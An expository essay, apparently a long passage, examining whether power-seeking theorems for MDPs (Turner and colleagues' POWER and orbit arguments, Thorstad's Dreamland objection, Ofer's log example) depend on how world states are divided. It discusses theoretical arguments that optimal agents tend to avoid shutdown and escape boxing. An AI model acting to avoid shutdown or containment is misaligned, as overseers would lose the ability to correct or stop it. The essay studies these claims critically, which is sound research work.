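# Whether counting reachable outcomes depends on how world states are individuated

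## What does it mean to say that one action keeps more outcomes reachable?

A convergent instrumental goal is one that is useful for achieving a wide range of final goals. Money is an everyday example, because nearly everyone can use it, even people who want quite different things. Steve Omohundro conjectured in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that very capable AI systems would have such goals. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard wording in 2012, writing that some means raise the chance of success for so many final goals, in so many situations, that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual candidates are staying switched on, gaining resources and preventing changes to one's own goals. In the essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), Alex Turner imagined three AI systems that maximise, respectively, paperclips, the blueness of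 a webcam pixel and the number of people who look happy. Shutting down any of these systems would thwart its aim, even though the three aims have almost nothing in common.

One possible explanation for why such different goals agree is a counting argument, which says that most goals favour an action because more outcomes can be reached after it. If a switched-off system has one possible future and a running system has thousands, the outcome that best satisfies a goal chosen without regard to this difference will most likely be among the thousands. The objection is that "more" depends on how the theorist divides the world into states. Someone who describes the switched-off world in enough detail can find thousands of outcomes there as well. Whether the objection succeeds depends on exactly what the theorist is counting, and we need the theorist's model to determine that.

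### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current state and action alone. Each state is a complete description of the situation in the model. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the state can be the whole game screen and the actions can be the moves open to the player. The game's program then determines the next state.

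The model represents a goal as a reward function R, which assigns each state a number that the agent collects at every time step it spends there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. An optimal policy earns the most discounted reward possible under R, and the total it earns from state s onwards is the optimal value, written V_R(s, γ). As γ approaches 1, the rewards the agent collects before settling into its long-run behavior matter less and less, and in the limit only its long-run average reward per step counts.

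A terminal state is one that the agent can never leave. The textbook chapter *Decision Processes* gives such states a reward of zero once the agent is inside, because there they mark the end of a task. In Turner's models, the agent stays in the terminal state forever and keeps collecting that state's reward, so a goal can rank one ending above another, and R can give "game over" the highest reward of any state.

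### One terminal state against three

In Turner's essay, an agent can either take candy, which is a terminal state, or wait. If it waits, it can then choose chocolate or a hug, both of which are also terminal. If we add a third terminal state after waiting, such as a nap, then taking the candy leaves one terminal state reachable and waiting leaves three.

If nobody knows the agent's goal, we can represent that ignorance by drawing each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes the rewards "independent and identically distributed", or IID. If the agent maximises long-run average reward, the steps it spends at the start and in the waiting state don't affect the average, and only the reward of the terminal state it reaches matters. So it waits unless candy has the highest of the four terminal rewards. Ties have probability zero because the distribution is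 continuous. The four draws are interchangeable, so each is the highest with probability 1/4, and waiting is optimal with probability 3/4.

The shape of the distribution plays no part in this. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, candy with reward x beats all three rivals with probability x³, and the integral of x³ from 0 to 1 is 1/4. Any other continuous distribution gives the same answer. More generally, let one action lead to m terminal states and the other to n different ones, and let F(x) be the probability that a single draw falls below x. The highest of the m rewards lies below x with probability F(x)ᵐ, and the highest of the n with probability F(x)ⁿ. The second maximum therefore exceeds the first with probability

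∫ Fᵐ d(Fⁿ) = n ∫₀¹ uᵐ⁺ⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(m + n).

If one action leads to two terminal states and another leads to 51, the best terminal state is among the 51 with probability 51/53, or about 96 per cent. Turner's essay applies the same reasoning to a small textbook grid with 11 squares, where the agent can stop on any square but can never leave one of them once it enters. That square has the highest reward with probability 1/11, so a patient agent avoids it with probability 10/11. Turner uses the square to represent shutdown and adds that the 1/11 falls towards zero the more terminal states the model has elsewhere.

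The probability that waiting is optimal depends on the discount factor γ, which sets how much the agent values future reward. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next state. Candy and the waiting state have rewards drawn from the same distribution, so the two choices are equally likely to be optimal. The probability for waiting approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

### POWER

Counting terminal states is enough for a model this simple. In larger ones the agent may circulate among states for ever, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure of how well placed it is in any given state. (Theirs is one of several such attempts. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also lists theorems by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, by Krakovna and Kramar, and by Turner and Tadepalli.) They start from the view that power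 is the ability to achieve a range of goals. V_R(s, γ) measures how well an agent in state s can do by the goal R. Average it over reward functions drawn from some distribution D, make two corrections, and the result is POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over R drawn from D, of (V_R(s, γ) − R(s)).

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s at this moment, which the agent can't control. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If candy has reward r, an agent that stays there forever earns r + γr + γ²r + ..., or r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first r and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r, so if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the POWER of candy is 1/2. For the waiting state, the same algebra leaves the highest of three rewards. The highest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so the waiting state has POWER 3/4. This equals the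 probability that waiting is optimal because the rewards are uniform. Under other continuous IID distributions, the POWER will generally be different, but the probability will be the same.

The two quantities can also rank actions in opposite orders. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner's correction to an earlier essay, describes someone who can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career, with college still open afterwards. Trade school keeps all three careers available, but if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is the right choice two times in three. In a small environment with this pattern, Turner and colleagues compute a POWER of 3/4 for the roundabout route and 2/3 for the direct one, while the roundabout route is optimal with probability only 1/3. So proving that an action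 leads to more POWER doesn't prove that most goals favour it.

Which outcomes count as reachable also depends on which policies are considered. POWER is calculated for the best possible policy, whether or not the agent could ever find it. There is a policy under which a person picks the winning lottery ticket, but as Turner and colleagues remark, it would be odd to conclude that this person has the power to win the lottery. In a model they describe, one branch has three terminal states and the other has two, but two of the three can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. POWER ranks the branch with three higher, although an agent learning by trial and error would in practice have more control on the other. To capture this, the paper includes a variant of POWER relative to the policies an agent actually knows.

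### "Most" reward functions without a probability distribution

POWER depends on the reward distribution D. If D always gives candy a reward of 1 and everything else 0, candy has POWER 1 and the waiting state has POWER 0. The early version of Turner's theory avoided this problem by assuming IID rewards, which is a strong assumption about goals. The 2021 paper uses a permutation argument instead.

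A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that can be made by rearranging its values among the states. Suppose candy has reward 4, chocolate 3, the hug 2 and the nap 1. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four terminal states. Candy gets the 4 in six of them, and one of the other three states gets it in the remaining 18, so three quarters of the versions favour waiting. This fraction comes from counting the versions, without assigning them probabilities.

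The general proof doesn't require listing the versions. If candy is strictly best in one version, swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate gives a version where chocolate is strictly best, so waiting is optimal. Repeating the swap restores the original version, so two different versions that favour candy can't produce the same version that favours waiting. At least as many versions therefore favour waiting as favour candy. Swapping candy with the hug or with the nap gives two more versions that favour waiting. All three are different because each has a different best state, so for every version that favours candy, at least three favour waiting.

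Turner generalised this in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* (2021). If one set of options fits into another k times without overlap, the larger set is optimal for at least k/(k + 1) of every orbit. Two terminal states fit into 51 twenty-five times, so the guaranteed fraction is 25/26. Turner conjectured a slightly higher bound of n/(m + n), where m and n are the sizes of the smaller and larger sets, which gives 51/53 here. He then extrapolated to the real world, where an agent that stays alive can do "trillions and trillions of things" and a dead one can do hardly anything, and concluded that nearly every version of every goal makes survival optimal.

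Under the paper's definition, most reward functions favour one action over another when, in every orbit, at least as many versions strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. This definition allows an even split. The theorems add conditions under which the reverse comparison fails, so that the tendency is only towards the first action.

A probabilistic claim about an unknown goal requires a probability distribution over reward functions. The permutation version instead makes a separate claim about each orbit. Since every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, this version requires no assumption about which orbits are likely. One can also permute a distribution over reward functions in the same way, and the result then holds for the orbit of every distribution. Permuting an IID distribution leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has a single member, and the older probabilistic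 result follows as a special case.

There is still an assumption that each version of a reward function in the orbit counts once. Turner and colleagues note that some versions may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorem rules out a reward function whose rearrangements mostly favour the smaller set of options, but it doesn't show how often designers will end up with one of the exceptions.

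### When one set of futures contains a copy of another

To extend the argument beyond terminal states, Turner and colleagues need a way to compare whole futures. Following a policy from a given state produces what they call a visit distribution, which lists the discounted time the agent will spend in each state of the model. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state. One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if some relabelling of the states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. The relabelling may only exchange states in pairs or leave them unchanged. When such a relabelling exists, exchanging the rewards in the same pairs has the same effect as exchanging candy and chocolate did above.

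The first group of results holds at every discount rate. If the futures available from one state contain a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward. Under further conditions on which states the agent can return to, an action whose futures contain a copy of another action's futures leads to more POWER for most distributions and is optimal for most reward functions.

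The candy model fails this test. Every route to chocolate goes through the waiting state, and relabelling states can't turn a one-step route into a two-step route. If the agent could also stay in the waiting state for ever, swapping that state with candy would satisfy the test. Turner and colleagues concede that such exact symmetries are hard to satisfy, and the theorem they expect to apply widely is about average reward, which the steps along the way don't affect. The theorem compares the shares of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. Suppose one set of these long-run distributions contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the agent's other worthwhile options. Then, for most reward functions, ending up in the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal.

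A corollary concerns shutdown. If an agent could remain for ever in any of at least three states, then for each of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave, and conclude that policies which maximise average reward tend to avoid it. They illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that has no score. The player can turn left into a ghost and die, or turn right and keep thousands of long-run possibilities open. Turning right is better under most reward functions, even if they bear little resemblance to the game's own scoring.

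All of this applies to optimal policies in finite models where the agent sees the whole state. In May 2023 Turner added a note to the 2019 essay saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. The mathematics still holds, and the objection about states concerns how people apply it.

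### What the count takes as given

Each of these results starts from a given set of states. A partition is a division of all possible situations into cells, where situations in the same cell count as the same. Choosing a model's states means choosing a partition, with one state for each cell. One partition is finer than another if it splits that partition's cells, and coarser if it merges them. For example, sorting moments in a game of Pac-Man by the exact picture on the screen is finer than sorting them by the level number shown there. Sorting by level is neither finer nor coarser than sorting by score, because moments in the same level can have different scores and moments with the same score can be in different levels. A model's level of detail is how fine its partition is.

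Every step above depends on the partition. A reward function gives one number to each state, so it cannot distinguish two situations in the same cell. In the IID calculation, each cell receives one draw, regardless of how much of the world it covers. The m and n in n/(m + n) are numbers of cells. POWER averages over a distribution D of reward lists, each with one entry per state. An orbit consists of the ways to rearrange rewards among a fixed set of states, so four terminal states gave 24 versions and five would have given 120. Containing a copy requires pairing states one to one, so it depends on which states there are. The permutation argument removed the need for a probability distribution over goals, but it still depends on the partition.

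Reinforcement learning theory deliberately leaves the choice of states open. In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, states can be anything from direct sensor readings to symbolic descriptions of objects in a room, and the study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* repeat this passage. This freedom is convenient for engineers, who can judge a set of states by whether the system learns its task, but an argument that counts reachable outcomes has no such test.

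Daniel Filan raised this problem with Turner in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the game-over state shows the final configuration of the board, so different games can finish in different terminal states, and a player who survives keeps many of them reachable. Filan asked what would follow if the last screen always showed only the words "game over". Turner replied that policies which maximise average reward would then not necessarily tend to stay alive. The maze, the ghosts and the moves are the same in both versions, which raises the question of whether the tendency to survive comes from the game or from how someone chose to distinguish its endings.

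## Can redescribing the same situation reverse the count?

In the earlier example, an agent can take candy or wait for a choice of chocolate, a hug or a nap, and waiting is optimal with probability 3/4. That model left out the candy's wrapper, which an agent taking the candy can leave pointing in any direction. A second model includes the wrapper and distinguishes k directions, which splits the one candy state into k terminal states that differ only in where the wrapper points. Both models describe the same agent, candy and alternatives.

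If rewards are IID, each of the k + 3 terminal states is equally likely to be the best, so a patient agent takes the candy with probability k/(k + 3). At k = 1 this is the original 1/4. At k = 3 it is 1/2, and at k = 9 it is 3/4, which is the original result with the two actions swapped. At k = 1,000,000 it is about 0.999997, and almost every goal seems to favour taking the candy at once.

Merging states changes the answer too. A third theorist records only whether the agent ended up with candy, so chocolate, the hug and the nap become a single state, "no candy". Each action now leads to one terminal state, and taking the candy is optimal with probability 1/2. If a theorist divides the candy side into k states and the other side into j, the formula n/(m + n) gives a probability of k/(k + j). Every fraction between 0 and 1 has this form, so a theorist who can find enough trivial differences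 can get any of them by choosing how to divide the states.

POWER shifts in the same way. Suppose the agent turns the wrapper after taking the candy and so can choose among k terminal states. With uniform rewards, the POWER of having taken the candy is then k/(k + 1), which exceeds the waiting state's 3/4 when k is more than 3. The permutation argument reverses at the same point, because the candy side then contains a copy of the waiting side plus at least one more terminal state. The theorem that supported waiting now supports taking the candy.

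The wrapper is a silly example, but two sensible ways of modelling the same game can also give different counts. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes a game of tic-tac-toe in which the agent plays O, the opponent replies by a fixed rule, and the final board repeats for ever. In one position, five of the agent's six moves end the game, and the sixth can still lead to five other final boards. Counting ten boards, the paper gives the sixth move a 50 per cent chance of being optimal and each of the others 10 per cent. With six squares empty, there is only one O on the board, so the agent can't complete a line on this turn, and each of the five game-ending moves must let the opponent win. If those five boards are treated as one outcome, an immediate defeat, there are six outcomes in total, and the chance for the sixth move rises from 1/2 to 5/6.

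### Differences the agent can't control

The formula k/(k + 3) holds only if the agent can choose among the k states. In the original model, leaving the wrapper pointing north and leaving it pointing south are equivalent actions in Turner and colleagues' sense, because they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Since the count is of states, adding equivalent actions never changes it. Once the theorist splits the candy state, the two actions lead to different states and are no longer equivalent.

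If the wrapper instead lands in a random direction, an agent that takes the candy can expect only the average of the k rewards, so taking it is better only when that average exceeds the best of the three rewards on the other side. With uniform rewards, the probability of that falls from 1/4 at k = 1 to 3/16 at k = 2. It approaches 1/8 as k grows, because the average settles near 1/2 and three independent draws all fall below 1/2 one time in eight. Splitting a state can therefore make the action that leads to it look worse. The theorems about copies don't compare the two sides here, since no relabelling turns one certain state into an even chance of several. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make their conditions hard to satisfy.

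### Why renaming states is harmless

Renaming the states doesn't affect any of the theorems, which Turner and colleagues prove by permuting a fixed set of states. If we exchange the names "candy" and "nap" throughout a model, every reward list and every orbit has a counterpart with the same numbers. Each action still leads to as many states as before, because renaming is one-to-one. But splitting one state into several, or merging several into one, changes the number of states, which no permutation can do.

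In the earlier example, candy, chocolate, the hug and the nap have rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 18 of the 24 versions favour waiting. Splitting candy into three states, each with reward 4, changes the list to 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, which has 120 distinct rearrangements. In six of them all the 4s are on the candy side, and in another six they are all on the waiting side. In the other 108 each side has at least one 4, so the two actions tie. The split therefore moves the same goal from an orbit that favours waiting by three to one into an orbit that favours neither action.

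Each individual goal still favours the same choice as before. If we carry the 24 original versions over to the finer model, giving the three candy states equal rewards, 18 of them still favour waiting. But these 24 no longer form one orbit. For example, the version with 3 for candy and 4 for chocolate becomes 3, 3, 3, 4, 2, 1, which isn't a rearrangement of 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1. The original versions are now spread over four orbits of 120, with six in each. The other 114 members of each orbit are goals whose rewards depend on which way the wrapper points. The coarser model can't represent these goals, and they account for the whole change in the count. Merging states similarly removes goals. Once chocolate, the hug and the nap are one state, no reward function can give chocolate a higher reward than a hug. "Most reward functions" therefore refers to a different set of goals in each model.

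This also shows that the result about shutdown depends on describing shutdown as a single state. The corollary that Turner and colleagues apply to shutdown concerns any given state in which the agent could stay for ever, and it remains true however finely states are split. Each of a million candy states has only about one chance in a million of being the best, even though together they almost certainly include the best. Turner's essay states the single-state condition: shutdown is unlikely to be optimal "if we represent hard shutdown as a single terminal state".

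### Thorstad's Dreamland problem

Thorstad objected to this step in 2024 and develops the objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which begins with a small environment from Turner and colleagues. The agent makes one irreversible choice between a left-hand room, a right-hand room and a shutdown state. In the right-hand room it can go from the entrance to either of two further states, and it can then stay there or move between them. The left-hand room is similar, except that in one of its two further states the agent can't stay and has to leave and come back. The futures available in the right-hand room contain a copy of those in the left-hand room, which in turn contain a copy of the single future after shutdown. More reward functions therefore favour the right-hand room than the left, and more favour the left-hand room than shutdown.

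Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states. The agent can move from any of these states to any other in one step, but it can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, its futures contain a copy of those in either room. By the same theorem, more reward functions then favour Dreamland than favour either room, at every discount rate. Thorstad supposes that each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. It would follow that most agents can be induced to count sheep, even if nobody can induce them to shut down.

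If the agent can also stay put in each dream state, Dreamland needs only three states to beat each room separately, one to match the room's entrance and two to match the states beyond it. But under IID rewards, a patient agent would find its best option in this three-state Dreamland slightly less than half the time, because the two rooms together also have three states to stay in, plus the back-and-forth route on the left. With a thousand dream states, it would find its best option there over 99 per cent of the time.

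Thorstad uses this case to pose a dilemma. Turner and colleagues could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remedy the danger by teaching their AI systems about Dreamland. Thorstad holds that an argument for existential risk has to identify a threat without an easy remedy. Alternatively, they could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for this reply, but argues that it abandons the kind of counting that produced the shutdown result. If agents would treat a large network and a single state in much the same way, we learn little about their attitude to shutdown by modelling it as a single state. In the 2024 version, Thorstad directs the dilemma at counting arguments that assume almost nothing about what an AI system's designers are trying to build,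 and adds that once theorists discuss how agents actually evaluate states, they can no longer use most of Turner and colleagues' results.

### Changing the world and changing its description

Dreamland differs from the wrapper example because someone would have to build it. The wrapper could always point in any direction, and the second theorist merely began to keep track of it. Building Dreamland would mean writing the internal processes and keeping a computer running so that the agent could go on choosing among them, and an agent in Dreamland can do things that a switched-off agent can't. As a rough test, the world has changed if the agent can now bring about a situation that it couldn't before, whereas only the description has changed if the theorist just distinguishes more situations.

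By this test, adding the nap to Turner's original candy example changed the world. The nap is a new option, so a theory about options need not give the same answer once it is added, and the probability that waiting is optimal rose from 2/3 to 3/4. Dreamland, taken literally, also changes the world, because it is in effect a third room, larger than the other two. It therefore doesn't show that the count depends on how we describe a situation. The wrapper does show this, because the two theorists agree on every fact about what the agent can do and still get different answers, 1/4 and 0.999997.

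A model could describe ordinary shutdown in more detail, with separate states for a switched-off machine that is warm or cold, or in a laboratory or a warehouse. Unlike in Dreamland, the machine can't move among these states at will, because it is off. But it can influence in advance which of them comes about, for example by choosing where to stand when someone switches it off, or what to leave in its memory. Enough differences of this kind would reverse the count, because they work like a wrapper that the agent places by hand. Differences that the agent can't influence work like a wrapper that lands at random. The objection to the shutdown result therefore doesn't need Dreamland, and it is stronger without it because it then concerns the same event as the result.

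Daniel Filan's question about Pac-Man combines both kinds of change. A programmer who replaces the final board with the words "game over" makes a small change to the world. A theorist who leaves the program alone and treats all the final boards as one state changes only the description. Turner has modelled the game both ways, with a generic "game over" screen in the 2019 essay and without one in the 2021 paper. Turner later answered that the agent's design determines which model is right.

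### How much of the dilemma survives

Suppose that someone really does build Dreamland. Turner and colleagues could then accept what the theorem implies about it and still deny that designers have found a remedy. The theorem concerns all reward functions on the enlarged set of states, and most of these distinguish between one dream state and another as sharply as between any other two states. A system that wants only paperclips is indifferent between counting sheep and counting goats, and a thousand more processes of this kind would do nothing to attract it. This defence is costly, however. If a majority of all reward functions is no guide to whether real systems would enter Dreamland, it is no guide to whether they would avoid shutdown either, unless there is some further reason to think that their goals are typical in one case and untypical in the other. (Thorstad also argues separately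 that permuted versions of an agent's values reveal little about how that agent will behave.)

A theorist who gives the other reply concedes less than Thorstad suggests, because she can merge some states and go on counting the rest. If an agent values all the dream states alike, we can merge them into one and count again, and more reward functions will favour either room than will favour Dreamland, as they did with shutdown. But the two further states in the right-hand room might differ only in which corner the agent stands in. If likeness is a good enough reason to merge the dream states, it may be a good enough reason to merge the corners too. If we also merge the states in the left-hand room, each of the three actions has one outcome, and the count favours none of them. A theorist who defends the shutdown result this way therefore needs a rule that merges the dream states and keeps the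 corners separate. The theorems can't supply such a rule, because they hold for any finite set of states that meets their conditions.

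## What happens to the count when the description gets finer, down to exact physical states?

A theorist with no rule for merging states could merge none of them and record everything. In online exchanges with Turner, a commenter who writes as Ofer worked out how this would affect the count, using the example of a student who is choosing between college and a gap year and writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, two different sequences of actions can't lead to the same state, because they produce different blogs. The states then form a tree, with only one route to each. If the student always has the same number of possible actions, the tree branches equally everywhere.

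With IID rewards, all the states at a given step of such a tree have the same POWER, because the futures ahead of one state exactly match those ahead of any other. No action therefore leads to more POWER than any other. In a finite tree, POWER can fall from one step to the next as fewer endings remain ahead, but the agent can't choose which step it is on.

In the candy example, an agent that has taken the candy can still make the three moves that would otherwise have brought it chocolate, a hug or a nap. The moves now achieve nothing, but a log records them, so the candy side also has three terminal states. With uniform rewards, each side has POWER 3/4, and waiting is optimal with probability 1/2. This is the same result as in the wrapper example with k = 3, but nobody has to choose k, because a complete log always adds exactly as many states as a tie requires.

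Turner proved a matching result about goals that assign value to whole action-observation histories, which record everything the agent has done and observed. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the agent chooses among b actions at each of T steps. Each sequence of actions produces one history, so bᵀ⁻¹ histories begin with each first action. Take two first actions, pair each history that begins with one of them with a history that begins with the other, and swap the values within each pair. As with the earlier swap of candy and chocolate, this matches every goal that favours one action with a goal that favours the other, so within every orbit, equally many goals favour each. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for such goals will tend to look like "random twitching".

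Ofer and Turner agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about how to interpret it. Ofer thought it absurd that adding a record that affects nothing else could remove the tendency to seek power, and blamed the use of independent rewards. Turner accepted that the tendency disappears. Once the state contains a log, it is easy to write a goal that rewards any given sequence of actions, by assigning a reward of 1 to states whose log begins with that sequence and 0 to the rest. Most goals in the new model depend on the log in a similar way. As in the wrapper example, the added goals cause the whole change, and the original model's goals still favour avoiding shutdown.

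### Flipping pixels

Adding detail doesn't always weaken the case for convergence, as Turner's example shows. An agent watches a small black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 steps, choosing one pixel to flip at each step. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it observes. If it flips any other pixel first, it keeps control for the whole episode.

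Suppose the image is a two-by-two grid of pixels. After flipping pixel 1, the agent can get only one observation history. After flipping pixel 2, it has 49 free choices among four pixels. Each choice produces a visibly different image, so it can get 4⁴⁹ observation histories, or about 3 × 10²⁹. If goals assign values to observation histories, all but a tiny fraction of the versions of any goal favour pixel 2 over pixel 1. With action-observation histories, 4⁴⁹ histories follow each of the two first actions, because the dead agent's choices now distinguish histories even though they don't affect what it observes.

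Turner also modelled the example as an MDP whose states show the current image, the time step and whether the agent is alive. The last image repeats for ever, so only that image matters to an agent that maximises average reward. Turner counted 16 possible last images for a surviving agent, one for each way of lighting four pixels, and so gave 16/17 as the share of versions that favour survival. But each step flips one pixel, so the number of lit pixels alternates between even and odd. The screen starts dark, so an even number must be lit after 50 flips. One image has no pixels lit, six have two and one has all four, which makes eight. The correct share is therefore 8/9, or about 89 per cent rather than 94.

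The table adds an even coarser description, which records only whether the agent survives. The shares are for goals that give no two outcomes the same value.

| What a goal can depend on | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Share of versions favouring pixel 2 over pixel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive or dead at the end | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Last image, and whether alive | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Observation history | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹/(4⁴⁹ + 1) |
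| Action-observation history | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 1/2 |

Each row is finer than the one above it. The share rises from one half almost to 1 and then drops back to one half, so a finer description doesn't consistently raise or lower it. Turner rated convergence as nonexistent for action-observation histories, strong for observation histories and moderate for goals about states. He suggested that a random goal over observation histories might therefore be far more dangerous in AIXI, an idealized theoretical learning agent, than a random reward function in an optimal reinforcement learner.

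However, the word "moderate" fits partly because the screen is tiny. On a screen of 100 by 100 pixels, an agent that survives can get 10¹⁹⁶ observation histories and about 10¹³³ different last images. Under either count, survival would be optimal for practically every version of a goal.

The last two rows can also differ very little in practice. As Turner noted, an observation history becomes an action-observation history if each observation includes the agent's previous action. For example, if a caption in the corner of the image named the last pixel chosen, and kept updating after the agent's death, the strongest tendency in the table would disappear.

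### Reversible physics and the traces of actions

Ofer made the more ambitious claim that a realistic environment records actions even without a blog or caption. If a state specifies the location of every atom, different actions disturb the atoms differently, and under deterministic and reversible laws of motion the difference never disappears. Ofer argued that any such environment therefore contains an implicit log, unless two actions have exactly the same effect. Turner likewise wrote that reversible dynamics amount to goals over action-observation histories if the agent observes the whole state.

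Reversibility doesn't guarantee that different action sequences end in different states. For example, suppose an agent can move a counter by +1 or −1 at each step on a ring of 100 positions. Both moves are reversible, and from any position they lead to different places. But of the four possible two-step sequences, forward then back and back then forward both return the counter to where it started, so the four sequences reach only three states. After ten steps, 1,024 sequences reach only 11 states.

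*Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) defines a process as logically reversible if it is an injection, which means that it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Moving the counter by +1 is an injection, and so is moving it by −1. For the states to form a tree, however, different combinations of state and action must also lead to different states. The ring has 200 such combinations but only 100 positions, so some combinations must lead to the same position. No finite set of states can distinguish every history forever, because T choices between two actions require 2ᵀ states. A log with ten blank cells, for example, can record only ten such choices.

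The physics of computation has a well-known case of the same mistake. Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that seems to reduce entropy, without increasing it elsewhere, by observing single molecules. In one version, the demon follows one of two routines depending on which side of a partition it finds the molecule. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, points out that each routine is reversible by itself but the program as a whole isn't. Both routines end by returning to the same first instruction with the same memory, so that instruction has two possible predecessors.

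Bennett's account of what happens next also explains why Ofer's claim is often right in practice. Landauer's principle holds that when two paths of a computation merge, entropy must rise elsewhere in the machine or in its surroundings. The machine and its surroundings together follow reversible laws, so the difference between the two paths can't vanish. It has to move out of the computer's memory into something like the motion of air molecules. If a real motor drives the counter, the two routes back to the starting position will warm the bearings in slightly different ways. Even with an ideal motor, whatever chose the moves may still have a record of which came first.

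So actions lead to separate futures because they leave traces, which an environment may or may not preserve. Some machines are designed to remove them. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes a reversible computer that records every step on a history tape, copies its answer to another tape and then runs backwards until the history tape is blank again. The tapes then hold the answer but no record of the steps that produced it. Ordinary actions leave traces that can't be erased this way, as when a robot crosses a room and disturbs the air, the floor and its own battery. Ofer's tree is therefore a good approximation for states that list every atom, over any period that matters to us.

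The word "reversible" has another meaning in this literature. Turner and colleagues apply it to a pair of states when an agent can get from either one to the other in one step, as with neighbouring positions on the ring. They prove that if rewards lie between b and c, the POWER of two such states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). For a patient agent, with γ close to 1, the difference is negligible. An agent that can undo its moves has little reason to prefer one starting position to another, even though its histories constantly merge. Similar POWER across states therefore doesn't show whether actions have lasting effects, since it can occur when none do or when all do.

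### A free agent, a boxed agent and a destroyed one

Physicists call an exact physical configuration a microstate, and a class of configurations that share large-scale properties a macrostate. We can imagine three agents in a laboratory, with two possible actions per step for ten steps. The first can move about and operate the counter. The second is in a sealed box, where its actions rearrange a few small parts but have no effect outside. Someone has blown up the third. We assume that every action leaves a lasting trace.

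The free agent has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of actions, and each leads to a different microstate of the laboratory. The boxed agent also reaches 1,024 microstates, because each sequence leaves the parts in the box arranged differently. If the destroyed agent has no actions left, only one microstate can follow. Suppose an earlier choice decides whether the agent will be free, boxed or destroyed, and rewards are independent across microstates. Destruction is then optimal with probability 1/2,049, while freedom and the box are equally likely to be optimal.

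If we record only the counter's position, the free agent can leave it in any of 11 positions. The other two can't move it, so each has a single outcome, which the free agent can also bring about by moving the counter forward and back equally often. No goal about the counter is a reason to prefer the box. At this coarser level, boxing an agent is as bad for its goals as blowing it up, whereas at the level of microstates, boxing does them no harm.

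A third button in the box would give the boxed agent 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, and the count would then favour the box over freedom by almost 58 to 1. Thorstad needed a specially built network of dream states to make a sealed region more attractive than an open room, but at the level of microstates, any box with enough movable parts is already more attractive. This makes the count a poor guide to danger. People put an AI system in a box to limit what it can do to the rest of the world, and the microstate count gives the rest of the world no extra weight.

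The figure of 1 for the destroyed agent depends on the agent having no further actions, and Ofer and Turner disagreed about this. Turner objected that Ofer's log would "supernaturally" go on recording the choices of an agent that had been blown to pieces, which a security camera wouldn't do. Once the agent is dead, it can't influence the recording, so the usual reasons to avoid death apply. Ofer replied that we can assume the log always detects what the agent chooses, or replace death with a box so small that being in it is practically the same as being dead.

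The formalism doesn't settle this. In an MDP, an agent has the same list of actions in every state, even a terminal one, so a dead agent formally continues to choose. AIXI is similar. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as an agent that treats itself as outside its environment, with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. An explosion could change what AIXI observes, but in the model it would still pick an action at the next step. A log added to such a model would therefore still have actions to record.

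For a physical machine, the count depends on whether any process whose output could vary is still running. Ofer described a sales chatbot that may continue to send messages after the customer has closed the browser window. If the state includes those messages, the bot has as many futures after the customer leaves as before. This count is reasonable because the program is still choosing words. If someone switches off the server, the messages stop, and a state that still included new ones would describe a different world. So Turner seems to be right about destruction and Ofer about the box. Even at exact physical detail, an agent loses options when it can no longer act, but it can lose nearly all its influence without losing any options.

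### Putting the agent inside the world

All these numbers were calculated as if the agent's actions came from outside physics. But a real agent is made of atoms, and a complete description of the world must include them. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) describes a model in which the next microstate depends on the present one, the agent's action and fixed laws. The agent's policy may use random numbers, but given the world's initial state and the random seed, only one trajectory is possible. In such a closed, deterministic world, the free agent, the boxed agent and the destroyed agent each have exactly one future.

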